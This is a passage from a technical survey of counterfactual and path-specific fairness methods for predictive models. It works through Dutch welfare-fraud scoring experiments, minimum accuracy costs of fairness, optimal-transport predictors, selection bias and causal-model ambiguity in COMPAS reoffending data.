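Suppose officials decided that income may affect the prediction directly, but not through a person's criminal record. The path A → X → Y would then be fair, and A → X → R → Y would be unfair. The predictor would need the person's income under their actual ethnicity for the fair path and under the baseline ethnicity for the unfair path.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable in this position a recanting witness, because it can have a different value on each path. They prove that even data from unlimited experiments do not, in general, determine the effect along one of the paths. The proof uses two models that predict the same results for every experiment but different responses for individuals. In a version for this example, X is 1 for a low income and 0 otherwise, and there are three equally common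 types of people.

| Type of person | Model 1: X if A = 0 | Model 1: X if A = 1 | Model 2: X if A = 0 | Model 2: X if A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, two-thirds of people have a low income if A = 0 and one-third if A = 1. Even an experiment that assigned ethnicity could not distinguish the models, because it would show each person's income under only one value of A.

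Now let R copy X, and let Y be 1 only if X and R are both 1. To change A from 0 to 1 along A → X → Y alone, we use each person's X under A = 1 in the equation for Y, but leave R at its value under A = 0. Nobody then has Y = 1 in Model 1, but everyone of the first type, a third of the population, does in Model 2, and the data are consistent with both results.

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) expresses the condition as a requirement that each arrow out of A carry only one value. R* meets it, because the arrow from A to X carries the baseline and the arrow from A to R carries the actual ethnicity. The officials' rule would violate it by putting both values on the arrow from A to X. Helwegen and colleagues therefore restrict the standard form of FairTrade to cases where the two paths through X are both fair or both unfair.

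Avin and colleagues note that the problem disappears in linear models, and *PC-Fairness* (2019) calculates a range for the effect when the data do not determine a single value. A trained decoder could also produce a single value, but that value would depend on how the model links a person's two incomes, and no data can verify that link.

### Accuracy under five constraints

The researchers balanced the welfare data so that about half the people had received a repayment claim, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. They randomly split the data 20 times into 85,274 profiles for training and 9,000 for testing. Without fairness constraints, an ordinary neural network was right 69.1% of the time, logistic regression 69.0% and a random forest 68.3%.

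They also calculated a parity score, which is 1 minus the absolute difference between the rates at which the model flags the two ethnic groups. A score of 1 means the rates are equal. The fourth column below gives each model's improvement over guessing as a percentage of the ordinary network's improvement.

| Inputs | Constraint, if the graph is right | Accuracy | Improvement kept | Parity score |
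|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Counterfactual fairness | 0.547 | 25% | 0.981 |
| Z, B | Counterfactual fairness | 0.586 | 45% | 0.977 |
| Z, B, R* | Path-specific, allowing A → R → Y | 0.584 | 44% | 0.978 |
| Z, B, R, X | None, only A left out | 0.668 | 88% | 0.964 |
| Z, B, R, X, A | None | 0.668 | 88% | 0.949 |

The largest drop, 8.2 points, is between the fourth row and the second, where the model loses X and R. No run used the recorded R without X, so we can't separate their contributions exactly. But R accounts for only five of the 78 entries in a profile, so most of the loss probably comes from X.

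Including R* made no detectable difference to accuracy. Accuracy was 0.2 points lower than with Z and B alone, less than the typical variation of 0.5 points between runs. Criminal records may still help predict repayment claims, since the formula shows that R* gives the predictor no more of a person's own record than Z already contains.

Leaving out only A also did not change accuracy, which is unsurprising because X includes the number of foreign-born parents. But the gap between the groups narrowed from 5.1 to 3.6 points.

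Even with every input and no fairness constraint, the auxiliary model's accuracy was 2.3 points below the ordinary network's. Helwegen and Braaksma attribute this gap to the causal structure, which limits the patterns a model can use. That explanation fits the causal model better than the auxiliary one. If the auxiliary model received the recorded variables unchanged, it had all the ordinary network's inputs plus Z. In that case, the gap may reflect differences in training or noise from Z more than the causal assumptions.

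We also can't tell from these results how much accuracy a better fair predictor could keep. In the law school data, Fair Add lost accuracy mainly because race and sex accounted for much of what was predictable about grades. Here, even the unrestricted model flagged the two groups at rates only 5.1 points apart. Most of the information in X probably has little to do with ethnicity, and a good estimate of Z would have preserved it. Predicting from Z alone gave 54.7% accuracy, which suggests that the autoencoder preserved little of that information.

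The accuracies would also mean something different outside a balanced sample. Suppose that 5% of all recipients would get a repayment claim, and that the predictor is equally accurate for people who would and would not. About 10% of the people it flagged would then get a claim if its accuracy were 66.8%, and about 7% if it were 58.6%.

### What the parity score can test

As with the law students, nobody can observe the counterfactual records, so Helwegen and colleagues used the parity score as a partial check. As expected, the gap fell from 5.1 points for the unrestricted model to 1.9 for Z alone. With 9,000 test cases, two groups of equal size and half of each group flagged, even a perfectly equal predictor would show a gap of about 0.8 points by chance.

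The score can still mislead in either direction. Like other group measures, it can hide opposite effects on individuals. Uninformative predictions also score close to 1, so part of the improvement may come from weaker prediction. But we should not expect a path-specific predictor that uses a fair effect of ethnicity to score 1.

The balanced sample is also a problem, because the researchers selected people partly by outcome. If ethnicity and Z both affect Y, they become correlated in such a sample even if they are independent in the population. Suppose A and Z are each 0 or 1, independent and evenly split. The chance of a repayment claim is 1% if both are 0, 3% if one of them is 1, and 9% if both are. In a sample that is half claims and half non-claims, Z = 1 for about 64% of people with A = 1 and 58% of people with A = 0. An autoencoder that makes Z look alike in both groups would then misrepresent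 the sample. Even a predictor that uses only the true Z could have a parity gap because of this correlation.

### What the labels record

Y = 1 means that a municipality demanded repayment. Everyone else has Y = 0, including people who received welfare unlawfully but were never caught. Some people with Y = 1 didn't know they were ineligible, so the label doesn't show intent to defraud. The researchers used features from before January 2015 and decisions from after it, so that the loss of benefits wouldn't reveal the outcome.

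Uneven checks would distort these labels, as uneven policing distorts arrest records. Suppose 10% of each group receives welfare unlawfully, and municipalities catch half of the cases with A = 1 and a quarter of those with A = 0. The recorded rates are then 5% and 2.5%, and a model that fits them well will treat the group with A = 1 as twice as risky. Unequal enforcement remains a concern in the Netherlands. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis at the benefits agency UWV, which found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly.

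A counterfactually fair predictor removes the effect of ethnicity on Y, whether that effect comes from unequal checks or from real differences in behavior. Helwegen and Braaksma point out that correcting a real difference makes predictions less accurate in practice, while correcting one that comes only from biased data can make them more accurate, even though they score lower on test data with the same bias. The 8.2 points lost in the experiment could therefore overstate the real-world loss, but it is impossible to tell by how much from these labels.

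The correction covers only ethnicity, so a fair predictor could still learn a tendency to check poor people more often, as in the policing example. The graph also has no variable for whether anyone investigated a person. Madras and colleagues separate the action from the result in their model, for example by using one variable for police presence and another for recorded arrests. A welfare model that did the same could at least represent the difference between not offending and not being checked, if records of the checks existed.

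### Auditing existing models

Helwegen and colleagues also propose using the autoencoder to audit a model whose workings are hidden. The auditor infers each person's Z and generates two versions of the dataset, one with actual ethnicities and one with ethnicity changed along the unfair paths. The audited model scores both, and any difference between its predictions indicates unfairness.

The first test used simulated data, with scores that measure the difference, so lower is better. A logistic regression scored 0.71, and a random forest scored 0.92. Fixing the contribution of A at a constant reduced the regression's score to 0.45. We would expect some difference to remain, because the model still uses features affected by A.

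The audit failed on the welfare data. The hidden models were 67% accurate on real profiles, but on reconstructed ones the logistic regression was only 57% accurate and the random forest 54%, so Helwegen and colleagues decided that the fairness scores would not be meaningful. This failure may also explain the poor results for Z. If the decoder cannot reproduce the patterns that predict repayment claims, it probably received little of that information from the encoder.

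### Welfare scoring in the Netherlands since then

In 2017, Rotterdam began using a machine learning model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The city suspended the model in mid-2021, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Rotterdam said it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, to screen new welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, part of a 2025 joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, analyzed its performance. Smart Check used 15 features, none of them a protected attribute, and was trained on past investigations. The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged.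 In its first test on recent applications, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens.

The city responded by reweighting the training cases. Among applicants whom past investigators had found worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to others. It did the reverse among applicants who had not been found worth investigating. This removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities in the test data. But when the city used the model on live applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations without being noticeably better at finding cases that warranted them. Amsterdam shelved it that November. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register, under *Researchworthiness*, lists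 Smart Check as out of use, though the entry still lists more equal treatment as one of its advantages.

Smart Check omitted protected attributes and reweighted the data without using a causal model, so its failure is not evidence against FairTrade. But the failure does show that a fairness result can reverse when a model is applied to new applicants, and Helwegen and colleagues tested FairTrade only on people from the same sample as the training data.

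Dutch institutions have since become more doubtful about technical fixes. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* (2026) describes a report that the computer scientist Hilde Weerts wrote for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Weerts concluded that fairness methods can measure a difference between groups but cannot determine whether it is justified. She suggested that the money might be better spent on preventing fraud. Van Trigt's *Amnesty International: stop met risicoprofilering* (2026) reports that Amnesty International wants the government to ban risk profiling. The article adds that there is strikingly little evidence that such algorithms work.

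FairTrade would also face a legal obstacle that Smart Check avoided. Its encoder needs ethnicity to estimate Z, so a municipality would have to process this data for everyone it scored. *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), a Dutch guide to fairness methods, warns that organizations generally need a legal basis to use such data. European privacy law sometimes makes exceptions for research into discrimination, but scoring every recipient is a different purpose.

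## Simulated populations: how much accuracy must be lost

The equations behind the welfare records were unknown, so the experiment could not separate the accuracy lost because of fairness from the accuracy lost unnecessarily because of the autoencoder. In a simulation, researchers write the equations themselves, so they know what each person's record would have been under another value of A and can calculate the smallest loss of accuracy that fairness requires. The usual measure is excess risk, the expected error of the best fair predictor minus that of the best unrestricted one.

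### The minimum cost under squared error

Let A be 0 or 1, with P(A = 1) = p. Suppose U is independent of A, and X and A together determine U. Let m₀(U) and m₁(U) be the expected outcomes of people with background U in groups A = 0 and A = 1, and let Δ(U) = m₁(U) − m₀(U) be the gap.

An unrestricted predictor can work out U and also knows A, so its best prediction is m₀(U) or m₁(U), whichever applies. A fair predictor can vary only with U, so its best prediction is the average outcome at that U:

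$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid U] = (1-p)\,m_0(U) + p\,m_1(U).$$

For someone with A = 1, this differs from m₁(U) by (1 − p)Δ(U). For someone with A = 0, it differs from m₀(U) by pΔ(U). Squaring these differences and weighting them by group size gives

$$p(1-p)^2\Delta(U)^2 + (1-p)p^2\Delta(U)^2 = p(1-p)\,\Delta(U)^2,$$

and averaging over the population gives

$$\text{excess risk} = p(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(U)^2\big].$$

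Random variation in Y adds the same error to both predictors, so it cancels. Zhou and colleagues prove this formula. No exactly fair predictor can have a lower excess risk, however the designer trains it. In the university example, the gap is 1 at every U and half the population has A = 1, which gives the 0.25 found earlier.

The factor p(1 − p) makes the total loss of accuracy small when one group is small, but most of that loss is in the predictions for the small group. If p = 0.1, the squared difference between the fair and unrestricted predictions is 0.81Δ² for people with A = 1 and 0.01Δ² for everyone else.

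How much accuracy is lost also depends on the form of the equations. Zhou and colleagues simulated populations in which X = A + U, and U and the noise ε in the outcome each have mean 0 and variance 1. The table applies the formula to two of these populations, assuming groups of equal size. The last row compares the variance each predictor explains.

| | Linear outcome | Cubic outcome |
|---|---|---|
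| Equation for Y | X + U + ε | X³ + U + ε |
| Gap Δ(U) | 1 | 3U² + 3U + 1 |
| Average squared gap | 1 | 43 |
| Error of the best unrestricted predictor | 1 | 1 |
| Error of the best fair predictor | 1.25 | 11.75 |
| Explained variance that the fair predictor keeps | 94% | 79% |

A affects X by the same amount in both populations. In the cubic population, the effect of A on Y is small for a typical person but very large for someone with an extreme U. The effect is 1 at U = 0 and 19 at U = 2, so a few people account for most of the lost accuracy.

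For yes-or-no outcomes, Zhou and colleagues use log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The smallest increase in log loss that fairness requires is then the conditional mutual information I(A; Y | U), which measures how much A reveals about Y once U is known. Log loss can increase by this amount without the predictor giving more wrong answers. Suppose that, at every U, the two groups are the same size and the chance of a yes is 60% for A = 0 and 80% for A = 1. The fair predictor estimates 70% for everyone, and its log loss is about 0.024 higher than that of the best predictor that uses A. But both predictors would answer yes for everyone and be right 70% of the time.

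### Combining factual and counterfactual predictions

Zhou and colleagues also give a way to compute the best fair predictor from an ordinary one. Let φ be the best unrestricted predictor, and let x′ be the features the person would have had with the other value a′ of the protected attribute. The fair prediction is

$$P(A=a)\,\varphi(x,a) + P(A=a')\,\varphi(x',a').$$

The weights are the groups' shares of the population. In the university example, φ = 2X − A. A person with A = 1 and X = 3 has U = 2, and would have had X = 2 if A had been 0. The two predictions, 5 and 4, average to 4.5, which equals 2U + ½.

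The "discrimination-free" insurance price also averages over the two groups, but it keeps X at 3, so it would give this person (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5. Only the version that changes X along with A is fair here. It is fair even if φ is a poor predictor, because changing A only swaps the two terms in the average. A designer can therefore apply it to an existing model without retraining, provided the counterfactual features are correct.

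Wang, Sridhar and Blei presented an earlier version of this idea in *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions* (2019). They adjusted a fitted predictor to satisfy counterfactual fairness, which they called affirmative action, and proved that the adjustment was optimal. In their simulated admissions data, a woman and a man both scored 85 on the test. The ordinary predictor gave the woman a 0.67 probability of admission and the man 0.84, while the adjusted predictor gave them 0.78 and 0.76. Zhou and colleagues object that the optimality results in a later paper by the same researchers assume that the other features are independent of the protected attribute, which would remove most of the problem.

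When Zhou and colleagues gave every method the true counterfactuals and the true U, their combination had the lowest error of the exactly fair methods. They take this to confirm that the combination is optimal. But a predictor trained on U alone estimates the same quantity, E[Y | U], so it should do equally well with unlimited data.

The difference probably comes from learning with limited data. The main experiments used a nearest-neighbor method, which by default averages the outcomes of the five most similar people. Among people with a similar U, some have A = 0 and some have A = 1, which makes the average noisier. In the linear population with equal groups, this noise adds about 0.25 to the error of the predictor trained on U. It adds about 0.1 to the error of the combination, which estimates each group's outcome separately before averaging. This is useful in practice but doesn't change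 the minimum loss of accuracy.

Real designers have to estimate the counterfactual features. If each estimate is off by at most e, and φ changes by at most L for each unit of change in the features, Zhou and colleagues prove that the average unfairness is at most Le. The error rises above the fair minimum by at most

$$p(1-p)\big(L^2e^2 + 2Le\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta(U)|\big).$$

With L = 2 and e = 0.1 in the university example, changing A shifts a prediction by at most 0.2 on average, and the added error is at most 0.11. The bound is reassuring when the mistakes are small, but their size cannot be determined from real data.

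To test the method under more realistic conditions, Zhou and colleagues trained a neural network on the law school records and used it to generate artificial students whose counterfactuals they knew but hid from the predictors. They also trained φ differently, adding an estimated counterfactual copy of each student labeled with the student's original grade. This version was fairer and more accurate than predictors based on an estimated U. The unrestricted predictor was still the most accurate and the least fair.

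### When the background variable is uncertain

The formula assumes that X and A determine U. If they don't, a predictor loses accuracy for a second reason. Suppose X = A + U + N, where N is luck on the day, independent of everything else, with variance ¼. Let Y = 2U + A, with equal groups.

Subtracting A from X leaves U + N. U accounts for 1 of the 1.25 units of variance in this sum, so the best estimate of U is 0.8(X − A), with a mean squared error of 0.2. Y depends on 2U, so this uncertainty adds 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 to the error of any prediction of Y.

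| | U known | U estimated from X and A |
|---|---|---|
| Best unrestricted prediction | 2U + A | 1.6(X − A) + A |
| Its error | 0 | 0.8 |
| Best fair prediction | 2U + ½ | 1.6(X − A) + ½ |
| Its error | 0.25 | 1.05 |

Requiring fairness adds 0.25 to the error in both columns. The other 0.8 of the fair predictor's 1.05 error comes from missing information, and the unrestricted predictor has that error too. Comparing 1.05 with the zero error of someone who knows U would wrongly attribute the whole error to fairness.

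The losses are not always this easy to separate. As with the students who could not take a test, a record can reveal more about U in one group than in the other. Suppose half of all drivers are aggressive and have one accident each, while the rest have none. Drivers with A = 0 have red cars only if they are aggressive, but every driver with A = 1 has a red car. Race has no effect on accidents, so the formula gives a loss of zero.

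An unrestricted predictor gets every driver with A = 0 right and predicts ½ for every driver with A = 1, for an average squared error of ⅛. Every driver with A = 0 would have had a red car if A had been 1, so a fair predictor must give them all the same prediction as the drivers with A = 1. It therefore has to predict ½ for everyone, and its error is ¼. The increase in error comes entirely from having more information about U for drivers with A = 0 than for drivers with A = 1.

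### Keeping more of each person's features

A poor estimate of U can also lose information that a fair predictor is allowed to use. Zuo and colleagues try to keep more of it by giving the predictor both the estimated U and the average of each person's actual and counterfactual features. On the Adult income and law school datasets, with sex as the protected attribute, they compared this predictor with one that uses only non-descendants of sex, including the estimated U.

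For each dataset they fitted two causal models with neural networks, one with a single set of background variables and one with separate sets for the features that sex affects and those it doesn't. In the table, "shift" is the average absolute change in a prediction when the person's sex changes.

| Data and background variables | Measure | Unrestricted | Non-descendants only | With averaged features | Shift: unrestricted | Shift: averaged features |
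|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, single set | Accuracy | 81.4% | 76.0% | 79.5% | 0.234 | 0.013 |
| Adult, separate sets | Accuracy | 81.7% | 78.6% | 79.3% | 0.229 | 0.016 |
| Law school, single set | Squared error | 0.866 | 0.890 | 0.869 | 0.135 | 0.066 |
| Law school, separate sets | Squared error | 0.868 | 0.878 | 0.869 | 0.134 | 0.108 |

The averaged features recovered between 0.7 and 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on the Adult data. On the law school data, they recovered most of the loss in squared error. But changing a law student's sex still changed the predictions, by half as much as in the unrestricted model in one case and 80% as much in the other. These changes are hard to reconcile with the paper's proof that the method is perfectly fair.

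Imperfect counterfactuals could explain both the accuracy and the unfairness. In the example with luck, suppose the network's counterfactual record leaves out N. The average of the actual and counterfactual features is then U + ½ + N/2, and the N/2 term gives the predictor extra information about the person. But starting from the counterfactual record, the average is U + ½, so the prediction changes. Part of the accuracy gain may therefore come from information that the designer could also have used with a consistent causal model. The remaining unfairness shows that the causal model used here is not consistent.

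The comparison with non-descendants is also incomplete. Zuo and colleagues do not report the shift for that method because they take it to be zero by construction. It would be zero only if the estimated U contained no information about sex.

### A closed-form solution from optimal transport

If X contains useful noise that neither A nor U determines, the best fair predictor should be able to use some of it. The method in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, which averages predictions across groups at equal ability and rank, does so. In symbols, for a person with background u and attribute a,

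$$f_0(x,a) = \sum_{a'} P(A=a')\,Q_{u,a'}(r),$$

where r is the person's rank among people with the same u and a when an unrestricted model sorts them by prediction. Q<sub>u,a′</sub>(r) is the prediction at rank r among people with the same u and attribute a′.

The paper proves that this predictor has the lowest squared error of any that meets its looser standard, which redraws the noise in the counterfactual. The proof assumes that U is independent of A, that the record determines U, and that predictions at each U are bounded and have a continuous distribution.

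The paper's simulation can be checked by hand. U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and noise N between −½ and ½. X equals U + N for people with A = 1 and −U + N for people with A = 0. The two groups are the same size, and Y is X plus a negligible error. The predictor can use X, U and A as inputs.

| Predictor | Prediction | Added squared error | Gap between groups at the same U |
|---|---|---|---|
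| Unrestricted | X | 0 | 2U |
| Demographic parity | X − ½ if A = 1, X + ½ if A = 0 | 1/4 | 2U − 1 |
| Optimal transport | N | 1/3 | 0 |
| U alone | 0 | 5/12 | 0 |

The method keeps N, which a predictor based on U alone discards, and this reduces the accuracy loss by 1/12. Demographic parity loses less accuracy, but A = 1 still raises the prediction for people with a high U and lowers it for people with a low U. These differences cancel in the group averages.

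The paper reports that the root mean squared error is 85 times the unrestricted model's for demographic parity, 101 times for optimal transport and 111 times for U alone. These ratios agree closely with the table, but they are so large only because the unrestricted model is nearly perfect, with an error of about 0.006. They are therefore a bad guide to how much accuracy is lost by requiring fairness.

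A designer who tolerates some unfairness loses much less accuracy. Let α be the share of the original unfairness that remains, measured by squared gaps between groups. The best predictor is then a mixture, with weight √α on the unrestricted prediction and 1 − √α on the fair one, and its excess risk is (1 − √α)² times that of the fair prediction. An equal mixture removes three-quarters of the unfairness with only a quarter of the fair prediction's excess risk, which in the simulation would be 1/12 instead of 1/3.

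Estimating the fair predictor takes a lot of data, because the method compares people within narrow bands of U. With n people, its bounds on unfairness and added error shrink roughly in proportion to n<sup>−1/3</sup>, so halving them takes about eight times as many people. The paper proves that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. The guarantee also requires the distribution of predictions to change smoothly with U.

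### When fairness costs nothing

When the record determines U, the fairness constraint adds no squared error only if the two groups have the same expected outcome at essentially every U. Equal average outcomes are not enough. In the earlier example where A has opposite effects on the two halves of the population, the averages are equal but the constraint still adds p(1 − p) to the squared error.

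A difference in averages does guarantee a cost. Since U is independent of A, the difference between the groups' average outcomes equals the average of Δ(U). The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so

$$\text{excess risk} \ge p(1-p)\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=0]\big)^2.$$

An analyst can calculate the right-hand side from recorded outcomes without knowing the equations. In the optimal transport simulation, the average outcomes are ½ and −½, which gives a minimum of 1/4. The actual loss in accuracy exceeds this minimum by 1/12 because the gap varies with U.

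In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) study what can be learned from the causal graph alone. They add a node for the prediction, with an arrow from each input, and a node for the accuracy that the model is trained to maximize. They say that the protected attribute A has a response incentive if every optimal predictor changes its prediction for someone when A changes. They prove that this happens exactly when every optimal predictor is counterfactually unfair, in which case any counterfactually fair predictor must be less accurate than an optimal one.

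To check whether a graph allows a response incentive, the designer first removes the arrow to the prediction from any input that cannot improve the prediction once the other inputs are known. Some set of equations consistent with the graph creates a response incentive if and only if a chain of arrows still leads from A to the prediction.

In their example, a university predicts grades from an applicant's gender and high school. Race affects which school people attend, the school affects the quality of their education, and that affects their grades. Gender affects none of these. The test removes the arrow from gender to the prediction but keeps the one from high school, so race can still affect the prediction through the school. The model therefore has an incentive to treat applicants differently by race, even though race is not an input. Removing high school from the inputs removes the incentive,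 but it also removes whatever information the school gave about education.

The example also shows that this incentive is distinct from the value of knowing someone's race. When the model's inputs include high school, its predictions are unfair by race even though adding race would not improve them. Removing high school stops the predictions from depending on race, but knowing race would then improve them.

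The criterion identifies what a graph permits, which may not happen under particular equations. In the red car graph, with both color and race as inputs, neither arrow can be dropped and the graph permits a response incentive. Yet the linear version has a perfectly accurate predictor, 2X − 2A, in which the two influences of race cancel. In the yes-or-no version above, they don't cancel, and fairness requires losing some accuracy. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot measure how strong an incentive is.

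They leave path-specific fairness to later work. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) addresses it for continuous attributes such as age. The paper requires a predictor not to respond to age along forbidden paths and to reproduce the real effect of age along permitted ones, so a constant prediction meets only the first requirement.

Sometimes no predictor can meet both requirements. Suppose age is allowed to affect predicted output only through experience, and a year of experience raises output more for younger workers. A predictor that reproduced the effect of experience at every age would have to use age directly. Edström and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for a predictor to satisfy both requirements, and an algorithm that trades one requirement off against the other when no predictor can satisfy both.

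### When the fair predictor is the more accurate one

So far, the training data have matched the test population. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, consider training data that overrepresent some people. They prove that the best fair predictor on such data can be the most accurate of all predictors in the full population.

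In a hypothetical population, half the people are ill and illness is unrelated to A. A hospital's database is missing half of the healthy people with A = 1 and half of the ill people with A = 0. In the database, two-thirds of the people with A = 1 and one-third of those with A = 0 are ill. If the only available feature reveals A, an unrestricted predictor learns these two rates, while a fair one predicts ½ for everyone.

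On the database, the unrestricted predictor's squared error is 0.222 and the fair predictor's is 0.25. In the full population, the unrestricted predictor's error rises to 0.278, while the fair predictor's stays at 0.25. Requiring fairness therefore reduces error by 1/36 in the full population, the same amount by which it increases error on the database.

The theorem covers two kinds of selection. In one, as in this example, people enter the data partly because of their outcome, and the overall rate of the outcome must be the same in the data as in the full population. This condition would fail if the database were missing only the healthy people with A = 1. Then 57% of its patients would be ill, and the fair predictor would overestimate everyone's risk. In the other kind, people enter because of their features. The overall rates then don't have to match, because people with the same unaffected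 features have the same chance of the outcome in both populations.

Both results also require the link between A and Y to be "purely spurious", which Anthis and Veitch use to mean that, once A is known, only the part of X that A does not affect carries information about Y. This excludes cases in which unequal schooling lowers people's later grades, and Anthis and Veitch list the restriction as a main limitation. Both results further require that nothing causes both A and the other variables.

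The researchers tested the idea on the Adult data with an invented protected attribute that changed people's recorded race but not their income. They then introduced a different bias into each of three copies of the data. The table shows the accuracy of predictors trained on the biased copies and of one trained on the unbiased data.

| Bias introduced | Biased data: unrestricted | Biased data: fair | Unbiased data: unrestricted | Unbiased data: fair | Trained on unbiased data |
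|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in recorded outcomes | 82.8% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Selection by outcome | 87.7% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Selection by features | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% |

Under selection by outcome, the fair predictor lost 1.6 points on the biased data but gained about a point on the unbiased data. It matched the predictor trained on unbiased data. Selection by features made almost no difference to either predictor, so that result only weakly supports the theorem.

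The theorem doesn't cover errors in recorded outcomes. When tested on the true outcomes, the fair predictor was still more accurate than the unrestricted one, but 4.7 points less accurate than a predictor trained on the true outcomes. Ignoring A stops a model from learning that errors are more common in one group, but it doesn't correct the errors.

The fair predictor in this experiment is the same kind of average as the discrimination-free insurance price. Anthis and Veitch prove that such an average is counterfactually fair when the link is purely spurious. The link isn't purely spurious in the red car example, where X carries information about accidents but race affects every part of X, so the average isn't counterfactually fair there.

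### What accuracy means when outcomes are biased

Discrimination can also change the outcomes, as in the university example, where it raises the later success of people with A = 1. In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) propose measuring accuracy in a fictitious world where protected attributes have no causal effect on the outcome. They argue that fairness and accuracy no longer conflict in that world.

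In the university example, which predictor is more accurate depends on the outcomes used to measure error. The unrestricted predictor is 2U + A and the fair one is 2U + ½. Against the recorded outcomes, their squared errors are 0 and 0.25, respectively. If nobody benefited from discrimination, everyone's outcome would be 2U, and the errors would be 0.5 and 0.25. The errors would be the same if everyone received the favored group's treatment, which would make every outcome 2U + 1.

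The fair predictor is therefore better in both imagined worlds, but it is still wrong by half a point for everyone. We cannot tell from real-world data which world to use. This doesn't matter for ranking applicants, because adding the same amount to every prediction leaves the order unchanged, but it would matter if the university admitted everyone above a fixed score.

Leininger and colleagues approximate the fictitious fair world by transforming the training data, then test the result by imposing increasingly strict fairness constraints. After the transformation, the constraints no longer reduced performance on simulated data or US mortgage records. In the simulations, they could also compare the transformed data with the true fair world. For the mortgage records, the test can show that the transformation removed the conflict between fairness and performance, but not that it produced the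 outcomes people would have had under fair treatment.

The right outcome to measure against also depends on the decision. If the university wants to admit the most talented applicants, success under equal treatment is a reasonable target, and a predictor that reproduces discrimination is inaccurate. If it wants to find graduates who will need help getting a job, it needs to account for the effects of discrimination. The fair predictor would overestimate the disfavored group's success by half a point, so some of its members might miss out on help.

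## Reoffending predictions: several causal models that fit the same data

Several causal models can fit real records equally well but imply that different inputs are fair. This problem doesn't arise in a simulated population, where the equations are known. Predictions of reoffending are a common test case. The news organization ProPublica released court records from Broward County, Florida, that give each defendant's race, age, juvenile record, prior offenses and current charge, and whether the defendant later reoffended. The records also include a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US judges use in decisions about bail and parole.

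People using the same records can disagree about how to treat the number of prior offenses. Those who think police arrest Black residents more readily will treat it as a descendant of race, while those who think race has no influence on it will treat it as a fair input.

### Two models that no experiment can separate

An example from Loftus and colleagues, in which changing A reverses every person's outcome, shows how serious the problem is. We can apply it to a yes-or-no feature X and compare it with a model in which A never affects X. The population is split equally between two types of people.

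| Model | Type of person | X if A = 0 | X if A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping | First | 0 | 1 |
| Flipping | Second | 1 | 0 |
| Constant | First | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | Second | 1 | 1 |

Under both models, X = 1 for half of each group. As with the two models of income in the welfare example, even an experiment that assigned A at random could not distinguish these two. But X is a fair input only under the constant model. Under the flipping model, the fair input is whether X equals A, which stays the same when both flip.

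No useful predictor is fair under both models. To be fair under the constant model, a predictor must give the same prediction for any two records with the same X. To be fair under the flipping model, it must give the same prediction for X = 0, A = 0 as for X = 1, A = 1, and the same prediction for X = 0, A = 1 as for X = 1, A = 0. A predictor that meets both requirements must give the same prediction for all four possible records.

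How much accuracy is lost by requiring fairness is just as uncertain. Suppose that people reoffend exactly when X = 1, and that the groups are the same size. Under the constant model, X is a fair predictor with no error. Under the flipping model, the best fair prediction is ½ for everyone, with a squared error of ¼.

Nobody believes that a change of race would reverse everyone's criminal record. But Loftus and colleagues point out that structural equations containing unobserved variables cannot be tested without further assumptions that are themselves untestable. They still think the equations are worth writing down if the unobserved variables have a clear meaning in the domain, because critics can then see what the designer assumed, and a later study may measure a variable that was once hidden. This is a reasonable defense of stating assumptions openly, but it does little to help a designer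 choose between two models today.

### Approximate fairness under several models

Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, try to avoid the choice by training one predictor to be roughly fair under several models at once. The models might disagree about whether an arrow exists, how much of a feature is noise, or which paths count as unfair. Because exact fairness under many models tends to leave only constant predictions, Russell and colleagues allow a small change. A predictor f is approximately fair if

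$$\big|f(x_a, a) - f(x_{a'}, a')\big| \le \varepsilon$$

for every person and every other value a′ of the protected attribute. Here x<sub>a</sub> stands for the person's actual features and x<sub>a′</sub> for the features they would have had under a′. If the record doesn't determine the background variables, the inequality has to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, given the record.

To train the predictor, they add a penalty to the usual loss:

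$$\min_f\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i,a_i),\,y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{a'\neq a_i}\mu_j(f,x_i,a_i,a').$$

The first term measures prediction error, and j runs over the m causal models. The penalty μ<sub>j</sub> is how much a person's prediction would change under model j, minus ε, or zero if the change is smaller than ε. For models with uncertain background variables, the penalty is an average over sampled values of those variables. The designer searches for the smallest λ that makes the predictor approximately fair.

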